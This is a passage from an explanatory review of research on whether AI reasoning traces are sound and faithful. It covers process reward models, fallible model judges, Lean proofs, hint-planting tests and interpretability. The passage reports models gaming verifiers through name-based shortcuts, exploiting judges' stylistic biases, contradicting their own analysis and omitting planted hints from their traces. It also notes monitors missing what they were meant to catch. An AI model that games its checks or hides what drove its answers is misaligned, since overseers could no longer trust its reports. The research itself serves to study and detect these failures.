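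The study of CIR and SR found a similar benefit on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Fine-tuning on 512 traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning raised SR from below 0.1 to about 0.75 and CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4. Accuracy also rose. Even two traces helped somewhat. The researchers trained the model only on the reasoning in the traces, so it did not learn the final answers directly from them.

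These gains are consistent with the medical experiment of Jiang and colleagues, in which imitating a teacher's traces increased the share of false steps. Jiang and colleagues checked each step against medical facts, while these studies tested whether a trace supports its answer, determines it or affects it. Fine-tuning on traces can teach a model to work towards an answer in writing, and a reward for correct answers can then strengthen that habit on problems where it helps, but neither stage checks whether the individual steps are true.

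## Grading the steps

Process supervision scores the steps of a trace, so a trace with a false step can lose reward even when its answer is right. A training run produces far more steps than people can grade, so developers usually collect labels for a sample of steps and train a second model, a process reward model, to predict the labels for the rest.

### Where step labels come from

In early work, people labelled the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a school mathematics problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it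 counted as incorrect.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes sampled continuations as the other main source of step labels. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, uses them. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score depends on how many of the finished solutions have the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the step might get 0.75. These scores have the same weakness as answer accuracy, because a false step still scores well if the model often recovers from it or can guess the answer. A stronger model can also label the steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro received each problem with its reference answer and marked every step as valid or invalid, and an 8-billion-parameter model then learned to predict those labels.

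*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a process reward model as a function that takes the question q, the earlier steps and the current step xₜ, and returns the probability that the current step is correct:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

If cₜ is the label, a common training loss is

−Σₜ [cₜ · log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) · log(1 − pₜ)]

The label can be 0 or 1, or a fraction such as 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains the model to predict at the last token of each step, so the model can score a whole solution in one pass.

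Developers then combine the step scores into one score for the solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.15. Multiplication also penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 give 0.54. Developers can use the combined score to choose the best of many solutions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

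### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. To train on answers, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned it on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. To train on steps, they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's human-written solutions. In both cases, they sampled 96 solutions per test problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

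The table also shows the trace error rate, which is the share of right answers with at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated it from 200 right answers per model.

| Training | Selection | Answer errors | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
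| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows the answers are about equally good, but the model trained on answers has many more faulty traces. One of these traces is for a problem about a man who uses six face masks a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the right number of masks for two days.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both raters must find an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For the model trained on human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

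An outcome reward model is trained only on whether a solution's final answer is right, but using one to select solutions greatly reduced trace errors. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. Using this reward model in reinforcement learning, instead of checking the answer directly, cut trace errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps may lead to good outcomes more often.

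Process supervision also improved answers on harder problems. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. The model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On more than 200 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

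The two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues had mostly shown the annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these were likely to fool the reward model. For a fairer test, they trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step labels from the large process reward model again worked best, followed by its labels for whole solutions. Checking only the final answer worked worst, which they attribute to solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues judged every reward model by the final answers of the solutions it chose. Their results therefore show that step labels help find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

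### What outcomes can reveal about steps

A learner that sees enough outcomes can sometimes work out the value of each step. Suppose a task has two steps, each done well or badly, and the reward is 1 when both are done well, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when neither is. By comparing these rewards, the learner can work out that doing either step well adds 0.5, even though nobody graded the steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version. The learner has n recorded attempts of H steps each, and knows only the total reward of each attempt. It chooses step rewards from a set of candidates ℛ so that their sums fit the totals as closely as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in its estimate of a new policy's expected total reward is then at most a constant times

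H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|ℛ|/δ)/n)

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action there to how often the recorded attempts did. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data are statistically no worse than step data, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

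The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. Suppose a new policy doubles the probability of one choice at each of ten steps. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. But a language model's situation includes all the text so far, so C is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the same guarantee needs 512 times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, their measure essentially becomes coverage of whole traces.

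The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data. It gives an efficient algorithm for many such problems, but also constructs a two-step problem with d unknown parameters in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d. With step rewards, a number that grows roughly as d² is enough.

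Neither result guarantees sound traces. The theorem of Jia and colleagues assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measure soundness, the assumption fails when two mistakes cancel and produce a right answer. The assumption holds if only the final answer is rewarded, since every earlier step then has a reward of zero, but in that case the guarantee covers only how often the model is right.

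Jia and colleagues also show that it matters how developers use sampled continuations to score steps. For example, a model might currently succeed 50% of the time after one opening step, though it could always succeed by continuing well, and 80% of the time after another, whatever it does next. If each step's reward is the success rate after it, the first path, with a good second step, earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the second earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so this reward favours the worse path. Rewarding each step for the change in the success rate avoids the problem. From a starting rate of 40%, the first path then earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the second 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

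### Checking claims with a chess engine

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find the best move in chess puzzles. A strong chess engine can estimate the chance of winning after any move, so a program can check a reasoning trace's claims about a position without a human or model judge.

They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 artificial traces with a fixed format. Each trace covers three candidate moves. For each one, it gives whether the move captures a piece, checks the king or forces mate, how play might continue, the advantage in pawns, and the chance of winning. The trace then gives the move with the highest chance of winning. The fixed format lets a program find each claim by its position in the text.

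Next came reinforcement learning with GRPO on 50,000 puzzles. One version of each model received a reward for the strength of its chosen move, as estimated by a separate network, and for correct formatting. The other also received a reward for its claims:

R = R_format + R_move + λ · Σₖ wₖ · rₖ

Here rₖ is the score for one type of claim, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. A claimed chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's estimate and none if it is 10 or more points off, with a linear decline in between. A claim of 82% when the engine estimates 87% therefore earns about 0.5. Another score depends on whether the final move is the one with the highest claimed chance. During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

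The table shows the results on new puzzles. Win-rate error is the average gap between the claimed and actual estimates, where 1 means 100 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 0.721 |
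| Qwen3-8B, reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for moves | 54.1% | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for moves and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Training on moves alone more than doubled the share of best moves found but made the reasoning much worse. In the Llama-based model, win-rate error rose by 112% and consistency fell by 68% (69% in the paper's abstract). Adding the reward for claims preserved the improvement in moves and brought win-rate error 17% to 30% below its level after fine-tuning.

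Missing win rates partly explain the poor scores. Kim and colleagues score an omitted win rate as an error of 100 points, and note that the models trained only on moves often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one for every move. They conclude that nearly 70% of the Llama-based model's moves contradicted its own analysis, but some of those moves may have come with no usable analysis to contradict. Smaller models did worse. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's error reached 1.0 and its consistency fell to zero, as one would expect if it had stopped giving win rates altogether, but it still found the best move 54.6% of the time.

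The models may have learned to favour checks instead. After training on moves alone, Qwen3-8B analysed 1.6 different moves per position, down from 2.2, and identified captures correctly 22% of the time, down from 40%. But its accuracy on whether a move gives check rose from 65% to 94%. In several sample traces, the models picked a checking move and claimed a forced mate that didn't exist. Checks are often strong moves in puzzles, so favouring them could improve the models' choice of move even when they misjudge the position.

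Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. A program checked whether each written calculation was correct and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Reward for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
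| Reward for answers and claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Training on answers made the traces less consistent but, contrary to the paper's abstract, slightly improved the calculations. In a model that had not been trained to reason beforehand, the score for calculations fell from 66.9% to 61.8%.

A program can check only the claims it can extract. The trace about face masks would pass the arithmetic check because 6 × 2 is 12, and the mistake was in the words around the calculation. Chess traces are unusual because an engine can check nearly every statement in them. In most subjects, a person or a model has to judge the steps.

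### How a judge's errors add up

Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad steps and 5% of good ones, and that its errors on different steps are independent. A solution passes if the judge flags none of its steps. A sound solution with ten steps passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the judge rejects about 40% of such solutions. If one of the ten steps is bad, the solution passes only if the judge misses it and flags none of the other nine, which has probability 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 6%.

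Whether these rates are good enough depends on how many solutions are sound to begin with. If 80% are sound and the rest each have one bad step, only about 2.6% of the solutions that pass are unsound. If 20% are sound, about 30% of those that pass are unsound. The judge also rejects sound solutions more often when they are longer, 14% of those with three steps and 79% of those with thirty, so training on its verdicts would favour models that write fewer steps, including models that skip steps a reader needs.

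Training also gives a model many chances to get a bad step past the judge. If the judge misses about 6% of bad steps and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 64 solutions that each contain one bad step. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions like the accepted one more common.

Majority voting helps if judges make different mistakes. With three independent judges of this quality, the share of sound ten-step solutions rejected falls from 40% to 7%, and the share of flawed ones that pass falls from 6% to under 3%. But judges built from language models tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't help if they all miss the same kind of bad step. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, reports that the votes of nine leading models used as judges carried only about as much information as two independent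 votes.

### How reliable model judges are

Finding the first wrong step in a solution is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in mathematics solutions labelled by human experts, or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). A model that accepts 95% of correct solutions but finds the first wrong step in only 20% of flawed ones scores 33%, whereas the simple average would be 57.5%.

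*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists scores for models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9% and GPT-4o scored 61.9%, both used as judges without special training. The best process reward model trained on automatic labels scored 73.5%, while Math-Shepherd, whose labels came from sampled continuations, scored 31.5%. Math-Shepherd scored 47.9% on school problems and 24.8% on olympiad problems, so it was weakest on the problems whose steps people would find hardest to check. Newer models have scored higher than all of these, but the results show that automatic labels can produce a poor judge of individual steps.

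More recent studies find errors in both directions. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested language models on judging solutions to linear equations, where a program can determine exactly which steps are valid. Models that judged standard solutions well often misjudged valid solutions that used an unusual method. Further training helped some models more than others, and majority voting sometimes made systematic mistakes worse. A model trained with such a judge could lose reward for using a correct but unusual method.

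Judges that grade whole responses often accept flawed ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites a language model that had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge with a strict symbolic checker on 400 responses. They disagreed on 59, all of which the judge accepted and the checker rejected. The judge gave credit for unfinished work, but the checker also rejected some correct responses. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), an audit of a proof judge found 13 errors, and in 10 of them the judge had accepted a solution missing an important step.

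However, some judges are too strict. In a test with artificially corrupted solutions, a reward model described in *Checking the Checkers* accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Judges can also assess the same model very differently, as the three judges in the medical audit of distilled traces did.

### When a model learns what its grader likes

A model trained against a judge can improve its score by reasoning better or by exploiting the judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some judges accept wrong responses containing short phrases unrelated to the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step judges bring back a weakness that automatic answer checks had removed, because a judge's prediction is easier to game than an exact check.

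Kim and colleagues saw signs of this in chess. They trained another copy of Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for traces that GPT-4o-mini rated as relevant, complete, clear and fluent. The model often wrote informally, questioning itself and thinking out loud. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini may have treated this style as a sign of careful reasoning, whether or not the claims were true.

Two other judges rated these traces well below those of the model trained on engine-checked claims. GPT-4o's average ratings were 2.2 and 3.4 out of 5, and Gemini 3 Flash's were 2.6 and 3.5. The comparison probably favours the engine-checked model, because the judges were instructed to credit specific moves and numerical evaluations, which that model's format always includes. They were also instructed not to check whether the numbers were accurate.

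More detailed instructions can make a judge less likely to reward style alone, as the marking schemes for mathematics did. But the reward model in that study still gave full marks to some unsound solutions. A developer who trains on a judge's scores therefore needs a different check, preferably by people, of whether the reasoning has improved.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check a whole argument exactly if the argument is written in a formal language such as Lean, which is widely used for this purpose. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and rules of logic. If the kernel has no bugs, any formal statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, so a reader can check that the author has not added a convenient assumption.

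This kind of checking avoids the errors that accumulate when an imperfect judge grades many steps. A judge that flags 5% of good steps rejects almost every sound proof with a hundred steps, but the kernel can accept a valid proof of any length that the computer can handle. A persuasive style doesn't affect the kernel either. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label steps, then trains a reward model on the labels so that it can judge proofs in ordinary language. The reward model can judge more text than the kernel can, but it can make mistakes.

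The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model has to prove that a shop never sells more than it has in stock, and writes this as "stock − sales ≥ 0" using Lean's natural numbers. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the statement is true however much the shop sells. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the proof doesn't show that sales stay within stock.

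A similar gap appears when a language model translates a trace into Lean one step at a time. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that in this setup the kernel checks the proof of each statement, but the language model still writes the statements and chooses the cases. If a trace covers x > 0 and x < 0 but omits x = 0, the kernel can accept both parts. It would catch the omission only if the model also had to prove the full theorem formally.

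AI companies already publish formal proofs with some of their mathematical results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check the entire argument for those results, but when there is a Lean proof, they mainly have to check that the Lean statement and its definitions match the theorem in the manuscript.

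### Sound steps and the source of the answer

A sound argument may still have played no part in producing the answer. In the earlier example of the square root of 2, if a model recalled the answer and then wrote out the standard proof, a human annotator, a good process reward model and the Lean kernel would all accept every step.

The same problem affects the consistency reward in the chess experiment. A model can earn it by estimating each move's chance of winning and then choosing the highest, or by choosing a move first and writing the highest number next to it. If the numbers match the engine's, either kind of model passes every check. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues altered the claimed chances in the traces so that the moves ranked differently. The model trained on moves and claims then changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on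 moves alone. Grading the original traces could not have revealed this difference, because a grader has only the text the model wrote.

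## Testing what an answer depends on

Kim and colleagues altered the claimed chances in their chess traces, which made their study an experiment on the model instead of a grading of its text. Such experiments change one possible cause of an answer, keep everything else the same, and check whether the answer changes. They differ mainly in the access they need. Anyone who can send a model questions can reword them. Other experiments require reading or editing the trace, seeing the probabilities of individual tokens, or changing the network's internal activations, and this last kind requires a copy of the weights.

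### Changing the question

Several tests in earlier sections changed the question: the one about the square root of 4, HANS, and Niven and Kao's negated claims. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) cites other studies in which accuracy fell after superficial changes to familiar problems or changes to the rules of routine tasks. But a fall in accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because the new questions may just be harder.

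Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoid this difficulty by having the model answer once and checking the same answer twice. In their tasks, a model reads descriptions of trains and their cars, along with which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. It has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The first check applies the rule to the trains as described. The second applies it to a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name, while colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. If T is the task, Φ(T) the renamed copy and H the model's answer, then

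H is a shortcut if it passes on T but fails on Φ(T)

A rule about red cars passes both checks. An answer that only repeats the labels of particular trains, identified by name, passes the first but fails the second, where those names no longer appear. Helff and colleagues call this method isomorphic perturbation testing. It needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose traces and weights are secret.

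They gave each model 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes the renamed check.

| Model | Solved, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
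| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

The models took most of their shortcuts on the harder tasks, and GPT-5 mini took more when given more computation. Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because none of the models trained without it took any. The comparison only partly supports this, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that did have this training also took no shortcuts.

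Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, changing only the check that supplied the reward. In the copy rewarded by the ordinary check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then diverged to a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. In the copy rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. Each copy was trained only once, on one type of task, but the result links the shortcut to the check rather than to the model.

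Passing both checks rules out only dependence on names. If every eastbound train in a task has a red car and, by chance, a short car, a rule about short cars also passes. A model that fails the second check may still be able to find rules, since GPT-5 mini at high effort solved 44% of the hardest tasks properly.

Pairs of questions can also expose a problem even when nobody knows the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of those answers is wrong, and the model can't have reached both by comparing X with Y.

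### Planting a hint

A researcher who can read the trace can add a hint to a question and check whether the trace mentions it. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint, then answers it again with a hint towards a different option, for example that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

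According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased models with suggested answers, or with example questions whose right answers followed a pattern, and found that these cues changed the models' answers without appearing in the traces. Young also reports a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

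Young then ran the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that invited the model to agree with someone else's opinion had one of the lowest average acknowledgment rates, 53.9%.

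These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for words related to the hint, checking the model's reasoning and the answer shown to the user separately. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%, so a user who saw only the answer would have found none of them in about two thirds of cases. But a word search also counts reasoning that includes both the professor's view and a statement that it was set aside.

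A further correction concerns answers that the hint didn't cause. Suppose a model picks C in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. Then at least 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75%, are due to the hint, but the rest might have been C anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) allows for this:

score = (share of traces that reveal the hint) / (minimum share of answers due to the hint), capped at 1

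If a reader finds the hint's influence in 45% of the traces that end in C, the score is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Without the correction, the score would be 0.45, which would overstate how often the model leaves the hint's influence out of its traces.

A model that mentions a planted hint has passed the test for that hint only. The test can't show whether the model would also report relying on a hospital's metal token or a telltale word, because researchers can plant only the cues they think of.

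### Cutting and altering the trace

A trace can mention everything relevant and still have no influence on the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes to the answer, one from the question through the trace and one directly from the question. To measure how much the answer depends on the first route, a researcher edits the trace and has the model answer again. The causal-importance reward described earlier uses one such edit.

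Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four edits to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. First, they cut each reasoning trace short after each sentence in turn and made the assistant answer immediately. Second, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the assistant wrote the rest of the trace and answered. In one problem, 30% of a group own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the group own at least four. When the other model changed the 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

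The score for each edit is roughly the average share of runs in which the answer differs from the answer given after the full trace. A score of 0 means the edits never changed an answer.

| Questions | Score, cut traces | Score, added mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
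| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the traces had almost no effect because the model could already answer the questions without them. On LogiQA, they often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered accuracy, so an answer can depend on a trace that doesn't improve accuracy.

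The other two edits tested whether the trace helps for some reason other than its content. Replacing it with a row of dots gave the model the same extra computation but no gain in accuracy. Rewording it left accuracy almost unchanged, so the choice of words probably did not encode hidden information that the model used.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions directly. These models are old and were not trained to reason at length. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step that 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4, write is necessary and sufficient for the answer. Like Young, it finds that training matters more than size.

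When the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the trace. It may also have detected and corrected the planted mistake, which requires reading the trace closely, or done the same reasoning internally before writing it down. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), which adapts these tests to single answers, classes all reasoning after the point where the answer stops changing as unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues hold instead that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still be faithful. They add that none of their experiments can resolve the question, because they had no independent way to observe what the model was doing.

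A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text may still omit other things the model used.

### When an incomplete trace is still informative

A transformer makes many calculations in parallel, and a readable trace has to leave most of them out. For this reason, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an unmentioned hint does not prove a trace is unfaithful. The trace may only be incomplete, and every reason it does give may be real.

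They ran the hint test on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of traces classed as unfaithful in every setting. They then tested the same traces in other ways. Replacing the whole trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so many traces that omitted the hint had contributed to the answer. A statistical analysis separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and showed that even an unmentioned hint influenced the answer partly through the trace.

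*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might change how the model frames the question at the start, tilt how it weighs the evidence at the end, or add a slight bias at every step. To tell these apart, a researcher has the model rewrite the trace many times from successive points and looks for where the mix of final answers shifts.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if given more attempts. They sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint, using the Pass@K formula but counting mentions instead of correct answers. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 in one model and stayed below 50% in the other two. For hints given as metadata or as black squares beside an option, more samples made little difference.

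The 90% figure is compatible with a low chance that any single trace mentions the hint. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces have a 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% chance of including at least one mention. A user who reads one trace would therefore usually miss the hint, even though an auditor who can draw many samples would probably find it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats a trace as a scratchpad that a model uses to remember intermediate results and make plans. It concludes from its experiments that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. The case is strongest when the model can't succeed without writing things down, as with GPT-2 Small on 11-digit multiplication. If a hint simply names an option, the model can follow it without mentioning it,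 because there is nothing to work out.

Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger, student researchers at Harvard, found this contrast on GPQA. They replicated the result that simple wrong hints produce large gaps between what models use and what they acknowledge, and compared these with complex hints that take several steps to work out. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a monitor reading the trace missed what it was meant to detect, even though the model demonstrably needed the trace to reach its answer.

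Researchers can check a trace without planting anything when the problem can be solved only by a known, limited set of routes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes tests built on such problems. A reader of the trace has to find evidence of the route the model took.

A correct answer is not a reliable sign that the reasoning trace behind it can be trusted. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right. It also found that models tended to be less certain of an answer when the answer step scored as more unfaithful, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across datasets and models.

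### Answers that come too early

A researcher who can see token probabilities can measure when a model commits itself, even if the answer never changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, interrupt the trace after each step and insert the marker that normally introduces the answer. The model then assigns a probability pᵢ to every token that could come next, and its commitment at that point is

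C = Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ

C is the negative entropy of the distribution, so values closer to zero mean stronger commitment. With base-2 logarithms, a model split evenly among four options has C = −2. A model that gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each has C = −0.24. The area under the curve of C over the whole trace is high if the model commits early.

The experiments required examples in which the model was known to have taken a shortcut. A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer was right with a cue present and wrong without it, or if its answer passed a flawed check but failed a correct one. Traces that succeeded without relying on a cue or a flawed check counted as faithful.

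On mathematics problems, the score from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ranked a random shortcut trace above a random faithful one 78% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of shortcut. On problems about what a piece of code does, the range was 64% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that code is harder because the answers are longer. Their measure uses only the first token of the answer, so it can overstate a model's commitment to the full answer when only the beginning is settled.

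Asking models how confident they were worked badly. In most settings, they reported lower confidence when taking a shortcut, even though their token probabilities showed that they had settled on an answer early.

Early commitment suggests that a model is using a shortcut but doesn't prove it, because a model that knows a fact also commits before it writes anything, as DeepSeek-R1 usually did on recall questions. Zhang and colleagues removed most of these cases by keeping only difficult mathematics problems, and they set the alarm threshold using labeled examples. A developer should expect more false alarms on an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions. The method would also miss a model that reasons properly for most of the trace and turns to a shortcut at the end.

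### Looking inside the network

Questions and traces show what an answer responds to, but not how the network computes it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. They built it from 30 million features, each rarely active and often representing a recognisable concept. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method in full.

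For a given input, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one contributed to others and to the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, which it could have done by recalling a similar sentence. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the answer depended on the intermediate step even though a shortcut was also present. A test that classifies each answer as either reasoning or shortcut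 would not show that the network used both.

The network added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, because the network had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the approximate path limits the total to, say, 88 to 97, the two paths together leave only 95.

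Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the memorised digit feature affects outputs by testing it in a different text, an academic citation where the network seemed to derive the year of publication from the journal's volume number. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

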